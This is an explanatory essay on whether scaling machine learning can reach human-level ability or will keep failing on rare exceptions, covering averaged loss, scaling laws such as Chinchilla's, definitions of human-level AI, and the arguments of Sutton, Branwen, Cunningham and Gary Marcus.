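# Can scaling alone bring machine learning to human level, or will it miss the exceptions?

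## What the dispute is about

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programmers fit a program to examples of a task instead of writing out the rules. Much of its progress over the past decade has come from scaling, which means using more computing power, more examples and larger programs while keeping the basic method the same. The scaling hypothesis is that scaling is enough to reach human-level ability across tasks. Critics say these systems learn what usually happens and fail on unusual cases, which are often the ones that matter. People on both sides use "average" and "human level" in several senses, and much of the dispute comes from switching between them.

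### How a model learns

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters. GPT-2, an early language model from the company OpenAI, had 1.5 billion of them, and its successor GPT-3 had 175 billion. Training starts from examples, each of which pairs an input with the right output. For a medical classifier that might be an X-ray and a diagnosis. For a language model it is a stretch of text and the word that comes next. The model produces an output for each example, a formula scores how far that output is from the right one, and the scores go into an average:

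$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and correct output of example $i$, $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $\ell$ is the error on one example. The loss $L$ is the average of these errors. The training program calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many thousands of times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step.

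Developers, though, want low error on cases the model has not seen. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, Zhao (2026) distinguishes the average error on the examples in hand, which anyone can compute, from the average error on all future cases, which depends on a distribution that nobody observes directly. The training distribution is the mix of cases from which the examples come. Both averages weight each kind of case by how often it occurs, so a function can fit very well on average and still, as Zhao points out, behave badly in regions of negligible probability.

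Language models then go through post-training. Developers tune the model on sample answers, then towards responses that people prefer. Increasingly, they also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model learns by trial and error on tasks such as coding, where a program can check the answer.

Scaling is usually called "brute force", which is a little misleading because it suggests trying every possibility. The computer scientist Rich Sutton traces the phrase to computer chess. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he writes that the system that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, and that researchers who had spent years building human understanding of chess into their programs dismissed it as brute force. The same thing happened in Go twenty years later, and it also happened in speech recognition. Sutton concludes that general methods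 which can use ever more computation end up beating methods with human knowledge built in. Transformer's July 2026 article *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes an example of the losing approach from the 1970s, when AI researchers asked doctors how they spot bacterial infections and coded the replies as hundreds of if-then rules, which left out whatever the doctors could not put into words.

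Sutton's lesson is weaker than the scaling hypothesis. It favours general methods over hand-built ones, but it leaves open whether the general methods now in use are the right ones. Someone can accept all of it and still think the next large gain needs a new way of learning.

### Four meanings of "average"

The complaint that machine learning "only gets the average right" can be a claim about the training objective. This is true in that the loss is an average, but the average includes rare examples. An average error reaches zero only when the error on every example is zero. A language model gives a probability to each possible next word, and its loss is lowest when those probabilities match the real frequencies. If one in fifty texts that name a tree names a yew, the best prediction gives "yew" a probability of 2%.

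It can also be a claim about output, that models give the typical answer to any request. There is good evidence for this. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models to name a tree, eight times each, and "oak" made up 95% of the answers. The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data. But averaging over the training text does not explain the pattern. When told to pick any word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time, though it ranks 113th in ordinary frequency among the 122 different answers they gave. Parikh calculates that drawing answers in proportion to word frequency would give the favourite in each category a share of about 12%, compared with the observed 63%.

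Most of the narrowing seems to come from post-training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared several versions of the open model Olmo 3 that share a starting point. The version first tuned on reasoning written by two other models lost 62% of its variety of meaning at that step. A version tuned on a broader mix was 38% below the starting point after the same step, and versions that went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%. Tuning on sample answers also minimises an average, so averaging cannot explain the difference; the data differed. Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, and an automated judge preferred the narrower models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time. Post-training does not always narrow output. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found some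 combinations of model and data whose output was too varied.

A different complaint concerns measurement. Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, mostly report a mean success rate, which measures average-case performance across all cases. The mean contains almost no information about worst-case performance, which is how badly a system does on the cases it handles worst. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that accuracy cannot distinguish a system that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails equally often but at random, or a formatting error from a deleted file. They treat reliability (how consistently and predictably a system succeeds) as separate from capability. They also leave their safety score out of their overall average, because good behaviour 99% of the time would hide a catastrophe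 in the remaining 1%. These are criticisms of how models are tested, and they would apply even if the model were flawless.

How much the worst case matters depends on the job. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that 99.9% accuracy is close to perfect for reading handwritten digits, where many of the remaining errors are ambiguous scrawls, but far too low for operating heavy machinery. It roughly estimates that American drivers make one fatal error in ten billion decisions, based on one death per 100 million miles and an assumed 100 decisions per mile. Commenters fairly objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one, so the estimate overstates their reliability. Even so, operating heavy machinery requires much higher reliability than reading digits.

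Finally, the complaint can mean that a system fails when a case is out of distribution, that is, different in kind from everything in the training distribution. Some of these failures are unavoidable. Zhao shows that if the training data contain nothing from some region, two different worlds can both fit the data yet differ inside that region, and no learner can be right in both. This kind of failure does not depend on averaging, since the hand-coded diagnostic program of the 1970s had no loss to minimise and could still fail on a patient whose illness its programmers had not foreseen.

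### Rare cases and exceptions

A rare case is one that seldom appears in the training data. An exception is a case where the usual rule or the most frequent answer is wrong. The verb "defenestrate" is rare but not an exception, because its past tense, "defenestrated", follows the usual rule. "Go" is an exception, because its past tense is "went", not "goed", but "went" is one of the most common words in English. Neither verb is much of a problem for a learner, which can apply the rule to "defenestrate" and sees "went" often. Cases that are both rare and exceptions are harder, because the usual answer is wrong and the training data contain few examples of the right one.

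An informative exception shows that a general belief is false or incomplete. Suppose a household believes that milk keeps until the date on the carton, then notices that cartons in the fridge door go sour days early. The date applies to milk kept on a cold shelf, and the door is warmer. The household should change its belief rather than memorise which cartons went off. But a system could give the right answer about every carton it had seen without making that change.

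The long tail consists of the many kinds of cases that are each rare but together make up a large share of all cases.

An average can mislead about one of these kinds. For example, a clinic might have 100,000 photographs of skin marks, 100 of which show a rare cancer that looks like a harmless mole. Classifier A calls all 100 cancers harmless and is right about every other photograph. Classifier B also makes 100 mistakes, but they fall at random. Classifier C catches every cancer but sends 200 people with harmless marks for needless biopsies.

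| Classifier | Mistakes on the 99,900 others | Mistakes on the 100 rare cancers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| B | about 100 | probably none | 99.9% |
| C | 200 | 0 | 99.8% |

A and B have the same score, even though A never finds the cancer. C scores lowest, but anyone who thinks a missed cancer is worse than two unnecessary biopsies should prefer it to A. A smaller test would be more misleading, because a random sample of 1,000 photographs has about a 37% chance of including none of the rare cancers, in which case A would score 100%.

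Real classifiers show the same pattern as these invented numbers. *No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) describes classifiers of lesions that do well overall but consistently label a rare, critical kind as benign. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) found a similar problem in a model that looked for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. They measured the chance that the model ranks an X-ray with the condition above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 on patients without one. The untreated patients are the ones in danger, and they made up only a fifth of the collapsed lungs in the test set. The researchers attribute the gap to the model having partly learned to spot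 the drain.

Rarity was not the only cause of the failures, however. In a second set of X-rays, of limbs and joints, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a model did best on images with metal implants, which made up only 11% of the abnormal images, and much worse on degenerative joint disease, which made up 43%. Metal is easy to see, while the joint disease was subtle and the doctors' labels for it were unreliable.

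### What "human level" could mean

"Matching human capability across tasks" is also ambiguous, because the comparison might be with an ordinary person or with the most capable people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal, would test a system on ten mental faculties, from perception to social cognition, and compare its scores with those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each. Shane Legg, a co-author of the proposal and co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. His "full AGI", as The Decoder reports, covers the whole range of human ability, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. *A Definition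 of AGI* (2025) requires the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult.

The comparison might also be with experts. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets out levels that start with an unskilled human and rise through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults. Even the 50th percentile is demanding, because the median radiologist reads X-rays far better than the median adult.

Experts' forecasts also differ greatly depending on whether they are asked about individual tasks or whole jobs. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Sarma and colleagues note that automation requires adoption as well as ability. That explains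 some of the 69-year gap, but probably not all of it.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a stricter test of whole jobs. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The experts' median forecast for when this will happen, assuming it happens this century, was 2050. The test still leaves out up to a tenth of these tasks in each occupation, and a critic of scaling would expect to find the exceptions there.

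Any such standard also depends on who picks the tasks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that the party making the claim usually picks them, and that systems which fail badly outside their training distribution routinely pass. The same paper also gives the best reply, which is that if a system does expert-grade work across a wide span of paid jobs, asking for further generality starts to look like metaphysics. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) adds that people differ too much to be a fixed reference point, and that human competence is itself an adaptation to a narrow range of familiar tasks. This is a bigger problem for critics of scaling than for its defenders, because it means a machine's failure on strange cases does not by itself put it below human level.

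### Where the sides part

Few people now dispute that scaling lowers a model's loss, or average error, and does so regularly enough for researchers to fit formulas, called scaling laws, to the decline. They disagree about whether a model whose average error keeps falling will eventually handle the rare exceptions too. On the optimistic view, more data supplies more examples of rare cases, and a larger model has room to learn them. Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist who now runs a start-up, told Transformer that a language model is like a net whose mesh gets finer with more data and parameters but always has small holes.

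They also disagree about cases that no amount of data will contain. No learner can do well on new cases if the old ones have no bearing on them, so the dispute is over how much structure old and new cases share in practice, and whether present models learn that structure or rely on shortcuts like the chest drain. Informative exceptions are harder still, because the system has to revise a belief that most of its training data support.

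They also disagree about the remedy. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks scaling language models will not reach human level and is building a different kind of system. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, takes a middle position. He told an interviewer that existing techniques might reach human level with some innovation, but he sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing.

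## The case that scale is enough

People who think scale is enough usually start with the history of the field. Sutton traces the results in chess and Go to the falling price of computation. Researchers tend to plan for the computers they have, which leaves adding human knowledge as the only way to improve a program. But far more computation becomes available in slightly more time than a typical research project takes, and in the long run the built-in knowledge can hold the program back.

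Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition that DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored in the 1970s. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants who used statistical models and much more computation. In computer vision, programmers used to write procedures for finding edges and simple shapes, but networks that learn what to look for did much better. Go programs improved once they could search possible moves and learn from games against themselves. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that can use any amount of computation.

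Sutton also argues that the world is endlessly complex, so programmers should build in only the methods for discovering that complexity. A hand-written rule covers the exceptions its writer thought of, while a learning system can pick up others from data. On this view, exceptions are a reason to prefer scaling. Sutton's examples are all successes, though, and many tasks lack the clear feedback that a Go program gets from winning or losing.

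### The scaling hypothesis

Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), written after OpenAI announced GPT-3, is the fullest early statement of the position. GPT-3 was 117 times larger than GPT-2 but used much the same design. Branwen had half expected the gains to be tailing off by that size, but they weren't. GPT-3 could also pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, an ability that GPT-2 lacked and that nobody had built in.

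Branwen distinguishes a strong scaling hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, scale is enough once researchers have one network design that they can apply to almost anything. As they train ever larger networks, sophisticated behaviour emerges because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data. In the weak version, which he attributes to DeepMind at the time, scale is not enough because a mind needs several different algorithms, and researchers must invent each one before they can scale it. Both versions require a great deal of computing power.

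Defenders of scaling often point to the brain. In Patel (2023), *Will scaling work?*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel stages a debate between an imaginary believer and sceptic. The believer notes that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect of a primate brain enlarged to its size. That suggests evolution got from monkeys to people largely by scaling, but we can't tell from a neuron count whether the wiring changed too.

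Branwen argues that larger networks do more than memorise. He calls networks "lazy" because they learn shortcuts first and keep them for as long as the shortcuts work. A network can store thousands of sums as a table in the space it would need for a general method of addition. But the internet contains too many sums to store, so at some point the general method takes less space than a table would. He cites a similar pattern in video games. Programs trained on hundreds of levels learned those levels one by one and got worse at others, while programs trained on thousands began to manage levels they had never seen. If this holds widely, more varied data will fix the reliance on shortcuts that critics complain about.

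### The scaling laws

The best quantitative evidence for the hypothesis is how regularly loss falls as models grow. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion on up to 23 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. They found that loss follows power laws, so multiplying a model's size by a given factor multiplies its loss by a fixed amount, whatever the starting size. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%, provided there was enough data. The shape of the network made little difference. They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must do so before the loss reaches zero.

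Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used more than 400 training runs to fit a formula with an explicit floor:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$L$ is the loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because nobody can know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. $A$ and $B$ set how large these extra losses are, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

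With the corrected constants discussed below ($E$ = 1.82, $A$ = 482, $\alpha$ = 0.348, $B$ = 2,085, $\beta$ = 0.366), a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens has a loss of about 1.97. The floor, $E$, accounts for 1.82 of that, and the terms for model size and data add roughly 0.08 each. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would take about a hundred times the computing power and lower the loss to 1.89.

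The loss falls by only 4%, but the part of it above the floor shrinks by more than half. The model's typical (geometric mean) probability for the correct next token rises from 13.9% to 15.2%, and a perfect predictor would reach only 16.2%. The formula therefore leaves little room for improvement on the average token, so the case for scale depends on that small remainder mattering a lot.

Hoffmann and colleagues disagreed with Kaplan and colleagues about how best to use more computing power. For ten times the computing power, Kaplan and colleagues had recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and using 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that both should grow equally, by a little over three times each. They traced much of the difference to how training programs make smaller adjustments towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues had planned every run for the same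 length and read off losses partway through, before those final adjustments. This made short runs look worse than if they had been planned as short, so extra data seemed less useful.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on the same computing budget as DeepMind's Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion, but it was trained on about four times as much data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, more than seven points above Gopher.

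Later work has revised the constants but not the main advice. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the runs from a published chart and found that the formula with its original constants fitted them badly. The fitting program had stopped too early and had given margins of error so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 runs. The corrected fit raises the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves a model like Chinchilla about a third less room to improve. It also implies about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, whereas the faulty fit implied about 70.

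Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed near 20 even though the published parameter counts could be off by as much as 15%. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) also has model size and data growing at almost the same rate, although its best ratio is about 36. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), more flexible curves fit the same data better than the Chinchilla formula but lead to similar advice. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, estimate that a popular shortcut for fitting the formula would waste 6.5% of a budget the size of Meta's for Llama 3, or about $1.4 million. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train small models on far more data than the formula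 recommends because small models are cheaper to run.

The more serious problem is extrapolation. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) took four published sets of training runs and looked for versions of the formula that matched the data at least as well as the standard fit. They then extended these versions to 300 times the computing power of the largest run. Depending on the data set, the versions' estimates of the computing power needed to reach the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Some forecasts at that distance do seem to be accurate. FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, a page about a family of open models, cites a 2026 report by the developers titled *Scaling Laws That Extrapolate 300× Past the Fit*. But it is hard to know beforehand which fit to trust. The laws are good evidence that loss will keep falling for a while, but much weaker evidence of how much computing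 power a particular loss will require.

### From better prediction to general ability

A falling loss matters only if the model also becomes more capable. Branwen argues that it must, because people produce text by thinking about a world. What they write next depends on facts, cause and effect, and what they want, so a model that predicted text as well as possible would have to take all of that into account.

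He describes the stages of learning in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. A model that guesses characters blindly needs eight bits. Learning that "e" is common and "z" is rare brings this down to about five, and learning to spell brings it to three or four. At about two bits, sentences start to make sense. After that the gains become tiny. Always choosing the right pronoun for a person named earlier in the text, instead of guessing between "he" and "she", saves less than 0.02 bits per character. People get to about 0.7 bits. By then there are no simple patterns left to learn, only cases such as whether ice cream in a freezer melts, or whether a character who died ten sentences ago can speak.

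Branwen argues that if only real reasoning can handle the long tail, as critics say, then a model that handles it must be reasoning. He adds that people differ little in everyday actions but a lot in rare decisions, one of which can put someone in prison, so a small average improvement may matter a great deal if it comes in those decisions.

There is some direct evidence that learning to predict text can give a network a model of what the text describes. Patel describes a network that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. The researchers could still reconstruct the positions of the pieces from the network's internals. Patel also reports that training on computer code makes models better at reasoning in ordinary language, which would be strange if they had learned only which symbols follow which. However,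 Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so it is far simpler than the politics of a dinner party.

This argument holds only if training, with the data and computing power people can afford, lowers the loss by improving reasoning and not mainly by adding facts and surface patterns. Perfect prediction may well require understanding, but no model predicts perfectly, and models with the same loss can have very different strengths and weaknesses.

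Scaling laws cannot settle the question because they predict only the average loss across all tokens. Suppose one token in every 10,000 depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a model goes from giving the right token a probability of 10% to giving it 90%. That large improvement lowers the average loss by only about 0.0002. Besiroglu and colleagues could read losses off the chart only to about 0.01, roughly 45 times that change, so a model could gain or lack the skill without any visible effect on the curve.

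Ability on a task can also change abruptly while loss falls smoothly. If a task takes ten correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time will finish about 11% of its attempts. At 95% per step it finishes 60%, and at 99% it finishes 90%. Researchers have since had some success fitting average benchmark scores directly to the computing power used in training. This is evidence that scale and ability are linked, although each benchmark score is itself an average over many questions.

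Branwen acknowledged the gap. He wrote that the argument had always felt like a magic trick, and listed ways it could fail: the necessary text might not exist, or a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason. He was persuaded because GPT-3 worked. But he wrote that he knew of no one who could say which abilities the next fall in loss would bring.

His own estimate shows how loose the connection was. He put GPT-3's loss at 1.73, about half of GPT-2's 3.3. But he seems to have mixed units, since he calculated the GPT-2 figure with base-2 logarithms, while the formula for GPT-3 appears to use natural logarithms, as Kaplan and colleagues do. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss would be 2.3 and the drop about a quarter. If anything, this helps his case, because the new abilities then came from a smaller fall in loss.

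The economist Joshua Gans has recently made the remaining worry more precise with an economic model. As Econlib describes it, he treats knowledge as a landscape of known points, and scale as adding more points. The average gap between points shrinks and average quality rises, but some gaps stay wide, and a user's question is more likely to land in a wide gap than a narrow one. If one gap is a mile across and the next is nine, the average is five miles, but nine out of ten random locations are in the wide one. Gans assumes this landscape rather than measuring it in real systems. A defender of scale could reply that a system that learns general rules fills many gaps at once.

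### How an imitator can beat the people it imitates

The economist Tom Cunningham (2023) argues in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that a model that learns by predicting what people write could do better than people. He gives several ways this could happen, and in the simplest of them averaging is a strength.

People make errors, and some of those errors cancel when their answers are combined. If a hundred people estimate a quantity, each typically off by ten units in an independent direction, their average will typically be off by one. A model that has learned the average answer will therefore be more accurate than most of the people it learned from. The same happens when people choose between two answers. If each of 101 people has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right about 98% of the time.

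Exceptions can make a majority less accurate than its members. On a trick question where each person has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Averaging removes only the mistakes that people make separately, and an informative exception is by definition a case where a shared belief is wrong.

Cunningham's next mechanism is specialisation, which makes "the average answer" a poor description of what a language model gives. People mostly write about what they know, so most of a model's training text about rivers comes from people who know about rivers. The model therefore learns to answer like a hydrologist about rivers and like an entomologist about insects, though no one person is both. This fails on subjects such as conspiracy theories, where the people who write most know least. In Cunningham's mathematical version, if two specialists each write about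 everything, the model learns a blend of their beliefs and does worse than each specialist in that specialist's own field.

A model can also combine what different people know to answer a question that none of them could. Cunningham shows this with a small system of equations, and restaurant prices can illustrate the same point. Suppose two diners know that soup, fish and wine cost £30 together. One also knows that the meal costs £22 without the wine, and the other knows that it costs £24 without the soup. Neither can work out the price of the fish, but someone who has heard from both can subtract £8 for the wine and £6 for the soup from the total to get £16. Cunningham's real-world example is translation between two languages when no living person speaks both, though he had not found a confirmed case.

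Cunningham's other two mechanisms are better assumptions and tacit knowledge. With better assumptions, a model might fit a cycle to astronomical records in which no astronomer had noticed one. The second mechanism relies on people's tacit knowledge, since they can often recognise a good summary or picture without being able to make one. A model that learns their judgements can search for something that scores highly on them. In one experiment Cunningham cites, people preferred summaries by a model trained on human ratings to human-written ones 70% of the time, though he adds that the human writers may have been aiming at something different.

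How much this proves depends on what counts as human level. A model can beat the average person, and even the best single person across a broad set of questions, just by cancelling out people's errors and combining their specialist knowledge. To beat the best person on every question, it needs to combine knowledge in new ways, start from better assumptions or draw on tacit knowledge. In 2023 Cunningham had no clear example of a language model answering a question that no human could. AI systems have since settled open problems in mathematics, but they were also trained on checkable answers, so they do more than imitate people.

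Trial-and-error training is part of the modern case for scale. Patel's believer says it becomes possible only once a model is large enough, because developers need some successes to reward. If a model solves a hard problem once in a hundred attempts, they can reward that success, and the rate may rise to ten in a hundred and then ninety. On this account, imitating people makes a model good enough to learn by trial and error, and there is no obvious reason for it to stop improving at their level.

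### One method, many tasks

The range of tasks a single model can do has probably persuaded the most people. Making one general network larger should not improve translation, arithmetic and programming all at once if each needs its own machinery. GPT-3 translated, did arithmetic, unscrambled anagrams and answered analogy questions from a university entrance test, all without specialised training. Econlib finds the same pattern in games, language and vision. For instance, AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing itself, without human openings or strategy, and surpassed programs built with extensive expert knowledge.

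Kaplan and colleagues tested their models on kinds of text that differed from the training data, such as books and Wikipedia. As the models grew, loss on this text fell in step with loss on familiar text, though it stayed higher by a roughly constant amount. This counts against the idea that scale improves performance only on what a model has already seen. However, the result is an average over ordinary English prose, and books are fairly similar to the web pages the models were trained on.

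The range of applications has continued to grow since then. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Branwen predicted that the same family of methods would take over video, music and the analysis of tables of data, a field where they had not yet displaced older techniques. In notes added in 2025, he judged the prediction about tables largely true and cited Suno and Udio, two companies that had taken up music generation.

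It is less clear that scale did this alone. Econlib argues that more data alone did not turn earlier designs into GPT-4, because developers also trained the model on people's ratings of its answers. Patel gave 70% odds in 2023 that scaling would lead to human-level AI by 2040, but he included better algorithms and hardware. Defenders can fairly say that learning from ratings and learning from checkable answers are also general methods that improve with more computation. That supports Sutton's lesson more than the strong scaling hypothesis, which is that scaling up everything about a single design is enough.

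The kind of failure that critics care most about occurs in image classifiers, which can go badly wrong when someone alters a picture in ways a person would barely notice. Branwen also predicted in 2022 that the largest models would overcome this through size alone. In a 2025 note, he called the prediction "not yet proven" and added that researchers had abandoned the line of work, partly because they had turned to small models.

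## The case that machine learning misses the exceptions that matter

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and the best-known critic of scaling, has made much the same argument since the 1990s, based on an experiment small enough to work through by hand. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism*, Marcus (1998) trained small neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten input units, one per digit, connected through ten "hidden" units to ten output units. A network trained on all 1,024 possible numbers learned to copy them. He trained another only on even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, and tested it on odd numbers. Given ten 1s, it would return nine 1s followed by a 0.

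Adding hidden units or layers, or changing the learning rate or the order of examples, made no difference. When Marcus informally asked adults about a five-digit version, they consistently expected the final 1 to stay a 1.

### Why the last digit stays 0

Two rules fit the even numbers perfectly: "copy all ten digits" and "copy nine digits, then write 0". Both have zero loss on every training example, so the loss gives no reason to prefer either. Which one the network ends up with depends on how training changes its connections. In back-propagation, the standard method, the connection from hidden unit $a$ to output unit $j$ changes after each example by

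$$\Delta w_{aj} = \eta\,(t_j - o_j)\,o_j(1 - o_j)\,h_a$$

Here $h_a$ is the activity of the hidden unit, $o_j$ is the network's output, $t_j$ is the correct output, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustments. The formula for output $j$ doesn't include the correct answer for any other output, so the tenth output gains nothing from what the first nine learn about copying. Its target is always 0, so it learns to give 0 for any input.

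The inputs have a similar problem, because a connection from an input unit changes in proportion to that unit's activity. If a digit is always 0, its connections stay at their random starting values. The outputs share a hidden layer, but Marcus (2003) argues in *Relations between Variables* that this is not enough, because each output must still learn separately how to use the hidden units.

Marcus accepts that the network's answer is not mathematically wrong, because the even numbers fit more than one rule, just as the same data fit both of Zhao's worlds. He argues that people reliably choose copying and the network reliably doesn't.

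Marcus argues that more examples of the same kind would not help. He trained another type of network, which predicts the next word, on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". It could not complete "a blicket is a". By the same reasoning, a network that had learned the pattern for 999 words would still fail on the thousandth. Training the network on the digit in another task did not help either. A network that had learned to copy all the numbers then learned to reverse the even ones, but it still could not reverse the odd ones. People who see WXH become HXW, and HKX become XKH, have no trouble turning SOC into COS.

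The ability seems to start early. In an experiment Marcus describes, seven-month-old infants listened for two minutes to sequences such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li". They then looked longer when new syllables broke the pattern ("wo fe fe") than when the syllables followed it ("wo fe wo").

Marcus defines the training space as all the inputs made up entirely of feature values that occurred in training. No training input had a 1 in the last place, so every odd number lies outside that space. He concludes from these results that networks of this kind can interpolate, which means handling new combinations of familiar features, but cannot extend a one-to-one rule like copying beyond the training space. He later told Leah Hoffmann, in *'Not on the Best Path'*, that approximating a function is not the same as learning it.

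The claim holds only for some ways of representing the network's input. Marcus points out that a network which receives the whole number as one quantity, through a single unit, can learn to copy any number from very few examples. But it can do little else. It could not learn a telephone directory, for example, because no formula connects the names to the numbers. A network with many units can learn the directory, but it has no built-in tendency to treat every digit alike.

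Jeff Elman, who designed the word-predicting network, thought the failure was unsurprising. In *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, he compares it to a cat that grows up without seeing horizontal stripes and never develops the brain cells to detect them. Infants in an experiment have heard the sounds before, even though the sequences are new, whereas a simulated network usually has no experience outside the simulation. Elman also trained a network on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" never appeared as the object of a verb. After enough training, it predicted "boy" as a possible ending for "the girl talks to", because "boy" was otherwise used like the other words for people. Marcus replied that this was a different problem, because Elman's network had to put a familiar word into a familiar category, while copying requires a new output for every new input.

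### Irregular verbs and "outgorbacheved"

The experiment grew out of an argument about how children learn the past tense. In 1986 the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a network that learned English past tenses from examples, without any explicit rule. The psychologist Steven Pinker, with Marcus and others, argued that the mind uses two systems. In their view, a memory that works by similarity suits irregular verbs, which come in families such as "sing, sang" and "ring, rang", while regular verbs need a rule that can add "-ed" to any verb.

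Pinker's example was "Yeltsin outgorbacheved Gorbachev". Nobody had heard the verb, and it resembles no common English verb, yet readers accept its past tense at once. The 1986 network had trouble with unfamiliar verbs. Marcus reports that when Pinker and Sandeep Prasada gave it invented ones, it produced "imin" as the past tense of "smeeb" and "freezled" as the past tense of "frilg".

"Outgorbacheved", like "defenestrated", is rare but regular. The exceptions here are the irregular verbs, which the similarity-based system handles. So the past-tense debate supports a claim about unfamiliar cases that still follow a general rule. It gives much less support to the claim that networks miss exceptions. Pinker's two systems would fail on a verb that is both new and irregular, as would Rumelhart and McClelland's single system.

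### The outlier problem

Marcus now applies the argument to all of current AI. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he writes that machine learning is "lousy at outliers", meaning circumstances unlike the training examples. He illustrates this with a crash involving a car with driver assistance and an overturned double trailer. In a Wall Street Journal video analysing the crash, Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, explained that the system had not trained on pictures of overturned double trailers. There were lights, but in unusual positions, and the system could not identify what was in front of it, whereas a person would have seen that something big was in the road.

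Marcus says a driver needs a general rule, "don't run into big things", that applies however the big thing is lying. As with "outgorbacheved", the rule still holds and only the appearance is new. But the rule is useless until something has recognised a big thing, and learning systems took over recognition because hand-written programs did it badly. The rule that adds "-ed" doesn't have this problem, because the verb is already labelled as a verb.

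Marcus concludes that nobody who understands the problem of exceptions can think human-level AI is close, since the problem has no general solution. This follows if human level requires coping with any situation that arises, but less clearly if it means matching the median adult on a fixed set of tests.

A related argument, which Marcus makes in *Breaking news*, is that "there will never be enough data; there will always be outliers." If the world keeps producing new kinds of cases, any finite set of examples will miss some of them. The post also discusses a study of models that handle both images and text, which found that equal steps of improvement required exponentially more data.

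An endless supply of cases is a problem for a system only if it needs an example of each kind, as multiplication shows. There are 8.1 billion ways to multiply one five-digit number by another, and about a hundred times as many with each digit added to both. No training set can list them all, and Marcus thinks this is why language models make mistakes on large products. But a calculator gets them all right without any examples. People also learn from a finite amount of experience, so finite data cannot be the obstacle by itself. The argument therefore depends on the earlier claim that networks do not extend rules beyond their examples. It also depends on how often the missing cases occur and how much harm they do, because new cases can keep appearing forever and still make up a shrinking share of what happens.

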